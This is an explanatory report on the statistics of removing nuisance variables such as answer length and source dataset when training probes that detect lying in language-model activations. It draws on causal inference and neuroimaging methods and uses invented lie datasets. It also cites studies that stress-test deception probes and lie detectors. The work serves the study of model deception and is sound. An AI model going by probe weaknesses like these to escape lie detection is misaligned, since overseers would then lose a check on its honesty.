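# Regressing out nuisance variables and the risk of removing the real signal

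## What does it mean to remove a nuisance variable?

A nuisance variable is a quantity that varies with the thing a researcher wants to measure, and that the researcher has decided to remove from the measurement. Removing such variables is older than machine learning. Medical researchers compare patients of the same age, and neuroscientists subtract the effect of brain size from brain scans before looking for differences between groups. Researchers who study the internals of language models do the same with a text's length, topic, or source dataset. They want to know whether a model internally represents some property, such as the falsehood of a statement, but in most datasets the false statements also differ from the true ones in other ways. Removal can fail by leaving the unwanted variable in place or by taking out part of the wanted property.

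### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) studies a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation.

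Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a property of the input from an activation alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned weights, and g turns the raw score into a prediction. With two classes, W reduces to a single vector w, which is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction and compares the result with a threshold. The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) needs no fitting, because its w is the average activation of the deceptive answers minus the average activation of the truthful ones. Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and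 1 is perfect separation.

High probe accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but it does not show what the probe detected. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for part of speech can succeed by detecting how common a word is, because frequency and part of speech are correlated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that such accidental correlations are easy to find because activations have so many dimensions.

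From here on, this report uses an invented example. A researcher collects 500 lies and 500 honest answers from a model and trains a probe to tell them apart. The lies average 60 tokens and the honest answers 30. 400 of the lies come from a dataset of role-play scenarios and the other 100 from a dataset of trivia questions, while the honest answers split the opposite way. The probe reaches 92% accuracy. But someone could reach 80% without looking at the model, by guessing "lie" for every role-play answer and "honest" for every trivia answer, and might do better still by counting tokens.

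Training does not favour a probe that detects lying over one that detects length or source. In *Excess Separability*, a study of whether models have memorised test questions, Braun (2026) writes that a probe trained on two sets of items "will use anything that separates them". Braun notes that on several popular benchmarks for detecting memorised text, a classifier with no access to the model scores well because the two sets differ in period, topic and style.

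Lie probes have the same problem in practice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight published probes on answers that models gave either as the default assistant or while playing a character such as a flat-earther. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 AUC on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that data every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. Two others hardly changed. The drop alone doesn't show that the probes relied on the prompt, because the new arrangement also made the true answer less likely than the false one and meant that it disobeyed the instructions.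 Prompts also matter in training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that across 2,000 deception probes, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

### Target, covariate, nuisance variable

In the invented example, the researcher wants to find lying, so lying is the target. Length and source are covariates, which means they vary with the target in this data. Properties nobody recorded, such as politeness or hedging, probably do too. A covariate becomes a nuisance variable when the researcher decides to remove its influence.

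Researchers therefore choose which variable is the "target" and which is the "nuisance", and they can't determine this by inspecting the data. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". They give the example of a study that predicts schizophrenia from brain scans and treats substance abuse as the nuisance variable. Another team could predict substance abuse from the same scans and treat schizophrenia as the nuisance variable.

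Whether length is a nuisance also depends on the researcher's purpose. If the researcher only wants to detect when this model lies, and its lies in real use are also long, length is useful evidence. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, build this into their definition: a variable that affects the scans counts as a confound only if its association with the target in the sample differs from the association in the population where the predictor will be used. A researcher who claims that the model has an internal representation of lying also has to ask why the lies are longer. Lies may need extra words to be plausible, or whoever wrote the role-play scenarios may have asked for full paragraphs. Whether length is a common cause of other things (a confounder) or a step through which lying has its effect (a mediator)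 is a causal question that can't be answered from the token counts, which would be the same either way.

### Three corrections

Residualization uses regression to predict some quantity from the covariate, then subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder. The quantity can be the activation itself. Di Cicco tested whether a model's activations at the last token of a programming task, before it had written any code, predict whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.657, so Di Cicco fitted a separate regression on prompt length for each of the activation's 2,560 numbers, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. With a categorical covariate, such as the dataset an answer came from, the regression predicts the average for each dataset, and residualizing subtracts that average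 from the value for every answer in the dataset.

A researcher can also residualize the scores computed from activations, rather than the activations themselves. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by regressing several indicators of hidden reasoning on the logarithm of output length. This also removed most of the correlation among the indicators, which the paper presents as an advantage. That is reasonable if the indicators were correlated only through length. But if hidden reasoning makes outputs longer, the regression may also have removed correlation that came from hidden reasoning.

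Or the researcher can train a regression that predicts length from the activation, take its weight vector w, and project that direction out:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

Barez and colleagues give this formula for removing a concept that a probe has found. Residualization subtracts a prediction based on length, so it changes an answer more the further its length is from the average, and doesn't change an answer of exactly average length. Projection, by contrast, removes the component along w from every activation, whatever the text's length, so it also removes anything else the model encodes along w.

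All three versions leave some nuisance variation in the data. A straight-line regression on length does not capture a jump between one-sentence and two-sentence answers, and a single projection can leave in other directions that predict length. Variation due to source also remains unless the researcher removes it separately.

Matched controls change which examples are analyzed, but not their values. The researcher pairs each lie with an honest answer of the same length from the same dataset, and drops any answer without a match. In the invented data, matching on dataset alone gives 100 pairs within role-play and 100 within trivia, so 600 of the 1,000 answers are discarded even before matching on length. Rao and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of matching, along with the difficulty of finding matches as the number of variables grows.

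The alternative is to construct the matched examples. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a small study of deception in open models, used prompts to induce lies that were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the plain questions with neutral filler until the token counts matched. A measure computed from the activations still scored the lie higher in all 20 pairs. Length could no longer explain the difference, but the role-play wording still could. Nyoma acknowledges a similar limitation for a linear probe in the same study. The probe transferred perfectly from geography to science and history, but it may have detected the template that every lie prompt shared.

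Matching leaves the covariate in the activations and only stops it from predicting the label within the matched set. It does not control for unmatched variables, and there are always some. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) calls it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build natural-language data in which length, wording and other features are completely uncorrelated.

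Concept erasure edits the activations so that no predictor of a given type can recover the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, if every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept. Researchers call this linear guardedness. In the running example, erasing source means making the average role-play activation equal the average trivia activation. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations, while INLP, an older method, uses repeated projections.

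Residualization on source also equalises the dataset averages, but it requires knowing which dataset each answer came from. LEACE's edit depends only on the activation, so a researcher can apply it inside a running model to text of unknown origin. Differences that averages do not capture remain. If role-play activations fell into two clumps on either side of the trivia activations, with equal averages, a nonlinear classifier could still tell the datasets apart.

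### Too little, too much, and how they look alike

If a correction removes too little, a covariate can be mistaken for the target. For example, a researcher who regresses out length but not source may report a lie detector that actually detects role-play.

A correction that removes too much also removes part of the target. Snoek and colleagues divide the information that predicts a target into "true signal", which is unrelated to the unwanted variable, and "confounded signal", which the two share. Regression removes all of the shared part. These labels suit brain size well enough, but they assume that the shared part does not belong to the target. If lying makes answers longer, some of the "confounded signal" is information about lying. In Di Cicco's result, the 0.842 that remains is good evidence that the probe used more than a linear trace of prompt length. The lost 0.039 is harder to interpret,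 because difficult problems may take longer to describe. In that case, part of the loss is information about difficulty, which bears directly on whether the code will work.

Suppose the activations in the invented data encode only lying. Honest answers sit at 0 along some direction and lies at 1, with enough random noise around both to give the probe its 92% accuracy. The role-play answers are 80% lies, so their average is 0.8; the trivia average is 0.2. To remove the effect of source, the researcher subtracts each dataset's average from its answers. The role-play lies move to 0.2 and the honest trivia answers to −0.2. These two groups make up 800 of the 1,000 answers, and the distance between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Accuracy drops to 77%, although the activations held no information about source beyond what lying supplied. Erasure reduces accuracy further, to chance, because the direction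 that separates the dataset averages is the lie direction, and equalising the averages deletes it.

If the activations encode only length, and the lies are longer by the same margin in both datasets, every step of the calculation stays the same.

| What the activations encode | Accuracy before correction | After subtracting dataset averages | After erasing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying only | 92% | 77% | 50% |
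| Length only | 92% | 77% | 50% |
| Source only | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The top row shows a true finding that the correction damaged, and the other two rows show false findings. A researcher who sees accuracy fall from 92% to 77% cannot tell whether the original result reflected lying or length. Even a drop to chance after erasure is consistent with all three cases.

A careless regression procedure can itself lower accuracy. When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of a whole dataset at once and then predicted gender from the scans, accuracy fell significantly below chance in some analyses, which nothing about the brain explains. Fitting the regression separately on the training portion of each split, as Di Cicco also did, fixed the problem. This fix doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the table, where the arithmetic is correct in every row. To choose between the rows, the researcher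 needs to know why the lies in the data are longer and why most of them come from one place.

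## When does adjusting for a variable correct a result, and when does it distort it?

Medical and social researchers face the same choice of whether to adjust for another variable when they estimate how much a treatment changes an outcome. Adjusting means comparing only cases that share the variable's value. Researchers can add the variable to a regression, analyse each stratum (the cases with one value of the variable) separately, or keep one stratum and discard the rest. The arithmetic is the same for any variable, but whether adjusting makes the estimate better or worse depends on what causes what.

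Researchers draw their assumptions about causes as a diagram, in which A → B means that changing A would change B. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. According to *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022), adjustment should block every non-causal path between the cause and the outcome and leave the causal paths alone.

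### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

A confounder causes both the presumed cause and the outcome. Adlakha and Kuo (2023), in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a primer for physics-education researchers, give the example shoe size ← age → reading ability. Children with larger shoes read better, but larger shoes don't improve reading. The association disappears among children of the same age, so adjusting for age gives the right answer. Adjusting for a variable can also remove confounding when that variable isn't itself the common cause. In the lie-detection example, suppose the people who wrote the role-play scenarios asked for both lies and full paragraphs. The diagram is then lying ← instructions → length → score, where the score is a number computed from the activations. Adjusting for length blocks this path even if nobody recorded the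 instructions.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. The classic example is smoking → tar in the lungs → lung cancer. Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, points out that an estimate of smoking's effect should include the large part that runs through tar, since smoking usually put the tar there. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have equal amounts of tar in their lungs leaves that part out. Cinelli and colleagues call this error overcontrol bias. In lie detection, the corresponding path is lying → length → score. A lie needs a cover story, the cover story takes words, and the extra words raise the score. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of lying's effect. Weissman notes that a researcher could make almost any effect vanish by including enough mediators in the regression.

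Overcontrol bias can shrink an effect, but it can also enlarge it or reverse its sign, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) had written in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* that it typically pulls estimates towards zero, and later authors repeated this. In the 2026 paper's simulated data, more educated women have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. Education also makes women less likely to smoke, and smoking raises the risk, so the reduction in smoking partly offsets the other ways education raises risk. Adjusting for smoking removes that offset, and the estimate rises to 13 points. A probe result that gets stronger after adjustment for length could be distorted in the same way.

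A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, use the example of a party where guests can get a fever from tainted sandwiches or from flu they already had when they arrived. In an invented version with 100 guests, suppose 20 eat the sandwiches and 10 have flu. The two are unrelated, so 2 guests have both, and everyone who ate the sandwiches or has flu gets a fever. Flu affects 10% of those who ate the sandwiches and 10% of those who didn't. But among the 28 guests with a fever, only 2 of the 20 sandwich eaters have flu, compared with all 8 of the others.

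The low-birth-weight paradox has a similar structure. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Birth defects and malnutrition also lower birth weight, and a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small for one of those reasons. Weissman adds that these other causes are more dangerous than smoking, which is why the smokers' small babies die less often even though smoking doesn't protect them.

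Researchers can adjust for a collider without noticing when they choose which data to include. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of a study of education and wages that uses only employed people and so adjusts for employment. Similarly, if a curator selects transcripts for a dataset for containing a lie or for being long, the long transcripts in the dataset will be honest more often than the short ones, even if lying and length were unrelated in the original transcripts.

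A proxy stands in for a variable that the researcher hasn't measured. Token count, for example, may be a proxy for how elaborate a cover story is. If a mediator causes the proxy, adjusting for the proxy partly adjusts for the mediator too. Schisterman and colleagues calculate how much this shrinks the estimate when the exposure changes the outcome only through an unmeasured mediator. If one unit of the mediator raises the proxy by b units, and the noise in the mediator and in the proxy each has variance 1, the adjusted estimate is the true effect divided by 1 + b². The estimate is therefore half the true effect when b = 1 and a tenth of it when b = 3. Adjusting for a proxy that causes the mediator does not shrink the estimate in this way, because the exposure can still change the mediator when the proxy is held fixed. Adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder removes too little, so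 some of the confounding remains in the estimate.

Schisterman and colleagues also analysed about 10 million US births from 1999 to 2001. Smokers' babies were 2.49 times as likely as non-smokers' babies to die in their first 28 days, and 2.03 times as likely after adjustment for birth weight. Researchers who adjust for a variable whenever doing so changes the estimate would take this drop as a reason to adjust. But smoking harms fetal development, and birth weight is a proxy for fetal development, so overadjustment could have produced the drop.

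### Before and after the cause

A simple rule would settle many of these cases, which is to adjust for variables fixed before the treatment and not for any the treatment could have changed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the second half of the rule to Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984. Suppose a treatment saves some weak patients who would otherwise have died. Comparing survivors then compares a treated group that includes those weak patients with an untreated group in which such patients have died. The treated survivors may look sicker even though the treatment harmed nobody. In general, such a comparison has a causal meaning only if the treatment doesn't change the adjusted variable.

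Rosenbaum's own position was less strict. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* (1984), he writes that for observational studies "no single course of action is appropriate". He describes two circumstances in which adjusting for a later variable may be advisable. The first is when it can plausibly substitute for an unobserved earlier one, as when second-year high school test scores stand in for scores from before high school. The second is when the groups differ substantially in something, such as hormone use, that nobody expected the treatment to change much. In both cases he recommends checking how the conclusion varies under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on the adjusted variable.

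The rule has other exceptions. Cinelli and colleagues show that a variable from before the treatment can be a collider, if one hidden cause links it to the treatment and another links it to the outcome. Adjusting for it then biases an estimate that was correct. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) gives a diagram in which adjusting for a variable from after the treatment removes confounding, because the variable sits on the path treatment ← hidden cause → variable → outcome. The scenario writers' instructions above have the same structure. Timing is also less helpful with text, because if a finished answer is a lie and is 60 tokens long, there is no record of which property was settled first.

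### The same correlations, different answers

A worked example shows how much depends on the diagram. Let T be how deceptive an answer is, L its length, and Y a score computed from the model's activations. All three are standardized, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T and L correlate at 0.5, T and Y at 0.5, and L and Y at 0.55. A regression of the score on deceptiveness alone gives a coefficient of 0.5. Once the researcher adds length, the standard formula for two predictors gives

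(r_TY − r_TL × r_LY) / (1 − r_TL²) = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.3

for deceptiveness, and 0.4 for length.

Suppose first that length is a confounder, with an arrow of strength 0.5 from length to deceptiveness, perhaps because longer answers leave more room for deception. The correct coefficient is then 0.3, the amount by which one standard deviation of deceptiveness raises the score. The unadjusted coefficient is too high by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the association that length creates by affecting both deceptiveness and the score.

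If that arrow runs the other way, so that deceptiveness makes answers longer, length is a mediator. An answer that is one standard deviation more deceptive is 0.5 standard deviations longer, which raises the score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, on top of the 0.3 that doesn't involve length. The total effect is 0.5, and adjusting for length removes two-fifths of it.

The three correlations are identical in both cases. Adlakha and Kuo make this point with even simpler diagrams, in which the third variable explains the whole association. The regressions with and without that variable give the same results whether it is a mediator or a confounder, but the correct estimate is the unadjusted coefficient for a mediator and zero for a confounder. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of the same correlations more precise. At least two other diagrams also fit these correlations.

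| Causal diagram | Total effect of deceptiveness on the score | Effect with length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length → deceptiveness; both → score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deceptiveness → length; both → score | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Deceptiveness → length; both → score; a hidden variable → length and score | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Deceptiveness → score; both → length | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the hidden variable might be topic difficulty. It raises length by 0.5 and the score by 0.3, while length raises the score by only 0.2. In the bottom row, length is a collider. This could happen if the researcher reads the activations before the model starts writing and counts the tokens afterwards, so that length can't have affected the score. Every row yields 0.5 before adjustment and 0.3 after. As Weissman puts it, calling one coefficient "true" and another "biased" is meaningless until someone specifies a causal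 question and the true causal model.

### When the researcher wants the direct effect

The last column of the table may often be the one that matters. A researcher who suspects that a probe counts tokens wants to know whether a lie would still raise the score if it were no longer than an honest answer, rather than the total effect of lying on the score. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, meaning the change in the outcome when someone changes the cause while holding the mediator fixed. Adjusting for the mediator is appropriate here, as Cinelli and colleagues say, and Smit and colleagues stress that an adjustment can only be excessive relative to a particular quantity of interest.

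The objection is right, but estimating a direct effect requires an additional assumption. To estimate a total effect, the researcher has to rule out, or adjust for, common causes of lying and the score. For a direct effect, the researcher also has to do this for common causes of length and the score. If topic difficulty affects both length and the score, length is a collider between lying and difficulty, and adjusting for it links the two. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) expresses the adjusted coefficient as the total effect, minus the part that runs through the adjusted variable, plus any unintended bias. In the third row of the table, that is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, although the true direct effect is 0.4. Randomly assigning which answers are lies would not fix this, because difficulty would still affect both length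 and the score.

The error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Several studies found that among people with diabetes, those who were obese had lower mortality. Viallon and Dufournet (2016), in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?*, construct a simple model in which obesity raises mortality, even with diabetes held fixed, but the association among diabetics is negative. If researchers have measured the hidden variable, they can correct the error by estimating the effect separately at each value of that variable and then averaging over the whole population. A direct effect may also vary with answer length. If lying raises the score in short answers but not in long ones, no single coefficient describes the effect.

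### Two causal graphs in one experiment

A probing experiment involves two causal systems that need separate graphs, but these diagrams treat the score as one more outcome, like mortality. The first graph describes how the texts came about, including the scenario writers, their instructions, the decision to lie and the words a lie requires. The second describes what the model computes as it processes a finished text, from tokens through the first and later layers to the output. Whether lying affects a text's length is a question about the first graph, and has no bearing on whether the model computes anything about lying, or in what order.

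The causal arrow between two variables can point one way in the texts and the opposite way in the model. For example, lying may make answers longer, while the model computes an answer's length in an early layer and uses it in a later one to estimate whether the answer is a lie, much as a doctor infers a disease from the fever it causes. Length is then an effect of lying in the texts, but the encoding of length is a cause of the encoding of lying in the model. Regressing length out of the later layer therefore removes some of the evidence behind the model's estimate.

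*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes encoding models, which predict brain activity from a stimulus, from decoding models, which predict the stimulus from brain activity. When experimenters randomize the stimulus, any brain feature that varies with it must be an effect of it. But a feature's usefulness to a decoder doesn't show whether the stimulus affects that feature. If the causal structure is stimulus → feature A ← feature B, B helps the decoder because knowing B makes A easier to interpret, although the stimulus has no effect on B. If it is stimulus → A → B, the decoder can ignore B even though B is an effect of the stimulus. The same limits apply to a probe, which is a decoding model because it predicts a property of the text from the activation the text produced.

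Residualization can give an irrelevant feature this kind of predictive power. Suppose one number in the activation encodes only the topic's difficulty, which is uncorrelated with lying. Difficulty and lying each raise length by 0.5, with all variables standardized as before. Regressing length out of the number leaves difficulty minus 0.5 × length, which correlates with lying at −0.29 because an answer that is long for its topic is more likely to be a lie. A probe can use a negative correlation as well as a positive one, so the correction has created a lie signal in an activation that had none.

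### Three questions about a model

Which adjustment is right also depends on which of three questions the researcher is asking.

Adjusting for length is correct when the question is whether the activations carry information about the target beyond what length provides. The researcher compares a predictor that has only the length with one that has both the length and the activation. Because this is a question about prediction, it doesn't matter why lies are longer, or whether length is a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Di Cicco's code-correctness probe is evidence of this kind, since it still did much better than prompt length alone after the length correction. But a positive answer establishes fairly little. An activation that encodes only topic difficulty would also improve the prediction, since difficulty and length together predict lying better than length does.

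To claim that a model represents lying as such is to claim that something inside it tracks lying itself, not just something that accompanies lies in this dataset. The researcher should adjust for confounders such as the writers' instructions. Consequences of lying, such as extra length, are harder to deal with. Without adjustment, the researcher can mistake a representation of length for one of lying, but adjusting for length also removes some of the signal from lying. Adjusting for every feature of the text doesn't solve this, because the text determines the activation, so there is no variation left to explain among identical texts, whatever the model represents. This is the extreme case of Weissman's warning about mediators.

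The researcher therefore has to decide which features are evidence of lying, such as contradicting a well-known fact, and which are incidental, and hold only the incidental ones fixed. Unlike an epidemiologist, who can't assign people to smoke, the researcher can write new texts in which lying and length vary independently. A probe that detects only length will fail to separate lies from honest answers on those texts.

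*Does the model use the representation?* Here the cause is an activation and the outcome is the model's behaviour, so the relevant causal graph describes the model's computation. The text is a confounder in that graph because it determines the activation and also influences the output by other routes. Regression across many texts can't reliably separate these routes. The researcher can instead edit the activation while leaving the text unchanged, which removes the text's influence on that activation.

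Researchers who edit a model's computation should not adjust for anything that comes after the edit. If removing a "lie" direction makes the model's false answers shorter and less convincing, comparing only replies of equal length would miss part of the effect, which is overcontrol bias again. Researchers do need to check whether the edit also changes the model's encoding of length at the point of the edit. If it does, they can't attribute the change in behaviour to lying alone.

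## What does regression subtract when the covariate and the target overlap?

Residualization uses only the activations and the covariate, so what it subtracts doesn't depend on why the covariate and the target vary together. The algebra below therefore applies even when a researcher has picked the right covariate for the right reason.

### The calculation

For one number in an activation, E, and one covariate, Z, the researcher fits the line a + bZ to E across all the texts, choosing a and b to minimize the total squared error. The slope is b = Cov(E, Z) / Var(Z), where the covariance measures how much E and Z rise and fall together and the variance measures how much Z varies. The residual is E − a − bZ.

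With several covariates, researchers put them in the columns of a matrix C, next to a column of ones for the intercept. For the j-th feature, X_j, Snoek and colleagues write the coefficients as

β̂_j = (CᵀC)⁻¹ CᵀX_j

and the corrected feature as X_j − Cβ̂_j. The researcher repeats this for every feature.

The residual has exactly zero covariance with Z across the texts used to fit the regression. This is a property of the whole set of texts, and subtraction can produce it in two ways. It can remove an effect that Z has on E, or it can add an opposite effect that cancels an association between Z and E that has another cause.

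### An activation that never depended on the covariate

The invented lie data illustrate the second case. Let W be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let Z be 1 for a role-play answer and 0 for a trivia answer. As before, half of the answers are role-play, including 80% of the lies and 20% of the honest answers, so W and Z have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose again that the activation encodes only lying, so E equals W plus noise.

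Role-play lies make up 0.4 of the answers. If lying and source were unrelated, they would make up 0.25, and the difference, 0.15, is the covariance of W and Z. The covariance of E and Z is also 0.15, because the noise in E is unrelated to source. The variance of Z is 0.25, so the slope is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. The fitted line therefore rises by 0.6 from trivia to role-play, even though source has no effect on E. Subtracting the line from E leaves W − 0.6Z − 0.2, plus the noise.

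| Answers | Number | Average of E | Average of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies | 400 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trivia lies | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Role-play honest answers | 100 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Trivia honest answers | 400 | 0 | −0.2 |

The average lie is now at 0.32 and the average honest answer at −0.32, so the gap between the classes has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The loss of 0.36 is the square of the correlation, because the correlation sets both the size of the slope and how much more often the slope applies to lies than to honest answers. In general, when the activation doesn't depend on the covariate, residualization multiplies the class gap by 1 − r². It removes 9% of the gap at a correlation of 0.3 and 81% at 0.9.

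The residual also contains −0.6Z, so the correction adds information about source to a feature that had none within either class. Before the correction, E did not distinguish role-play lies from trivia lies. Afterwards, the two differ by 0.6 on average. At the noise level that gave the probe its 92% accuracy, the AUC for telling them apart rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this offset for any linear score. Let d be the gap in average score between the classes within each covariate group, the same in both groups, and let β be the difference in the target's frequency between the groups. If the groups must have equal average scores overall, then their averages within each class must differ by −β × d. Here β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and d is 1.

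The accuracy a probe loses, such as the earlier fall from 92% to 77%, also depends on the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, every group would still lie at least four standard deviations from zero, and a probe with its threshold at zero would make almost no mistakes, even though the class gap would have shrunk by the same 36%. Stable accuracy after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction left the target signal intact.

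A researcher can recover the size of the gap by dividing the class gap in the residuals by 1 − r². Suppose the activation also depends on source, so that E = aW + cZ plus noise. The pooled slope, fitted to all the answers at once, is then c + 0.6a, and the residual is a(W − 0.6Z) plus noise and a constant. The real effect of source, c, is gone from the residual, whatever its size. The class gap is 0.64a, and dividing it by 1 − r² gives a. Regressing E on W and Z together gives a directly, because it in effect removes Z from W as well as from E. Geneticists who correct a trait for covariates and only then relate the residuals to a gene variant don't remove the covariates from the variant, so their estimates shrink towards zero as the correlation between variant and covariate grows.

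Probing studies mostly report accuracy or AUC, though, and no such division corrects those metrics. A large value of a can still come from length instead of lying if the lies are longer in both datasets.

### Two parts of a covariance

The law of total covariance gives the general form of the example. It splits the covariance of E and Z into the average covariance inside the classes and the covariance between the class averages. For a binary target, He and colleagues write it as

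Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

where q is the share of texts with W = 1, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of E and Z within each class, μ₀ and μ₁ are the class averages of E, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each class with Z = 1.

The first two terms measure how the activation covaries with source among lies and among honest answers. The last term is a product, so it is zero if the activation doesn't distinguish the classes or if source is equally common in both. Otherwise it is nonzero, even when the model doesn't represent source at all. Pooled residualization uses a slope based on the whole sum. In the worked case, the within-class terms are zero and the last term is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15, so everything the regression subtracts comes from the association between lying and source.

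The same identity holds for the residual. Source has a variance of 0.16 within each class, so the added −0.6Z creates a within-class covariance of −0.6 × 0.16 = −0.096. The last term is now 0.25 × 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.096. The two cancel, so the residual has zero covariance with source even though it still differs by source within each class.

A more sophisticated linear correction cannot avoid this. If the left side is zero and the last term is not, within-class covariance must cancel the last term. He and colleagues prove that when target and covariate are associated, a representation that has no overall linear association with the covariate, and whose classes still differ on average, must keep a linear association with the covariate inside at least one class. This applies to LEACE, which sets the same covariance to zero. After applying it to chest X-ray data, He and colleagues could still detect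 the covariate within classes. A researcher can change the data so that target and covariate are no longer associated, give up the average difference between the classes, accept the remaining within-class association, or stop requiring zero overall covariance.

### Slopes fitted within a class or a reference group

A researcher who drops that demand subtracts only the within-class part, by regressing E on W and Z together and then subtracting only the Z term. Subtracting the W term too would remove the target. The researcher needs labels for W only to fit the regression. For a new text whose truth is unknown, the researcher subtracts the fitted Z slope times that text's value of Z.

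| What the activation encodes | Class gap before correction | After subtracting the pooled slope | After subtracting the within-class slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only (W) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Covariate only (Z) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (W + Z) | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1 |

By these figures, the within-class slope looks better in every respect, since it removes a false result entirely and leaves a true one intact. But it also leaves in the association that runs through the target. In the top row, someone who can detect lying from the corrected activation can still guess that a lie came from role-play and be right 80% of the time.

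Researchers dispute whether that counts as a failure. Snoek and colleagues set aside slopes fitted in a single class because this procedure "does not disambiguate the sources of information driving the decoder". He and colleagues permit inference through the target, because anyone who knows W can make the same guess without the activation, and they count only within-class information as a leak. He and colleagues seem to be right when the question is whether a model encodes lying, because an activation that encodes only lying should pass, and pooled residualization penalises it. Snoek and colleagues' argument is stronger when the regression might be wrong. If source or length affects the activation nonlinearly, the within-class correction leaves a remainder that can correlate with the target, whereas the pooled slope at least guarantees that the residual has zero covariance with the covariate.

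Neuroimaging researchers have long used a version of the within-class slope. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, wanted to classify 80 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 79 healthy people from brain scans while controlling for age. They fitted the regression on age in the healthy participants and applied it to everyone. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that changes with age in healthy people are due to ageing, while those in patients also include the disease, so a slope fitted on patients might remove disease-related change too. Hamdan, More and colleagues (2023), in *JULEARN*, offer this method as an option in a software library for cross-validated prediction.

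Suppose, as an invented example, that a brain region loses 2% of its volume per decade of healthy ageing, and Alzheimer's disease reduces it by another 10%. The patients are on average ten years older than the controls, ages within each group have a standard deviation of five years, and the groups are equally large. The raw gap in volume is 12 points. Adjusting for age with the slope from healthy ageing removes 2 points and leaves 10, which is the effect of the disease. The slope fitted to both groups together is 7% per decade, because most of the covariance between age and volume comes from the disease. Adjusting with that slope leaves a gap of only 5 points.

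Correcting for age with a slope estimated from healthy controls preserves every difference between patients and controls of the same age, whatever its cause. If patients decline faster with age than controls, the extra decline stays in their corrected scans. This is presumably desirable in a study of the disease.

The equivalent for lie detection would be to fit the slope on length among honest answers only. This can fail when the lies are longer than any of the honest answers. Suppose the honest answers run from 20 to 40 tokens and average 30, and a number in the activation rises by 0.01 per token up to 40 tokens and then stays flat. A 60-token lie has the value 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the average honest answer. The slope from the honest answers predicts 0.6 at 60 tokens, so the correction moves the lie to −0.2 and the average honest answer to 0, which doubles the gap that came from length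 and reverses its sign.

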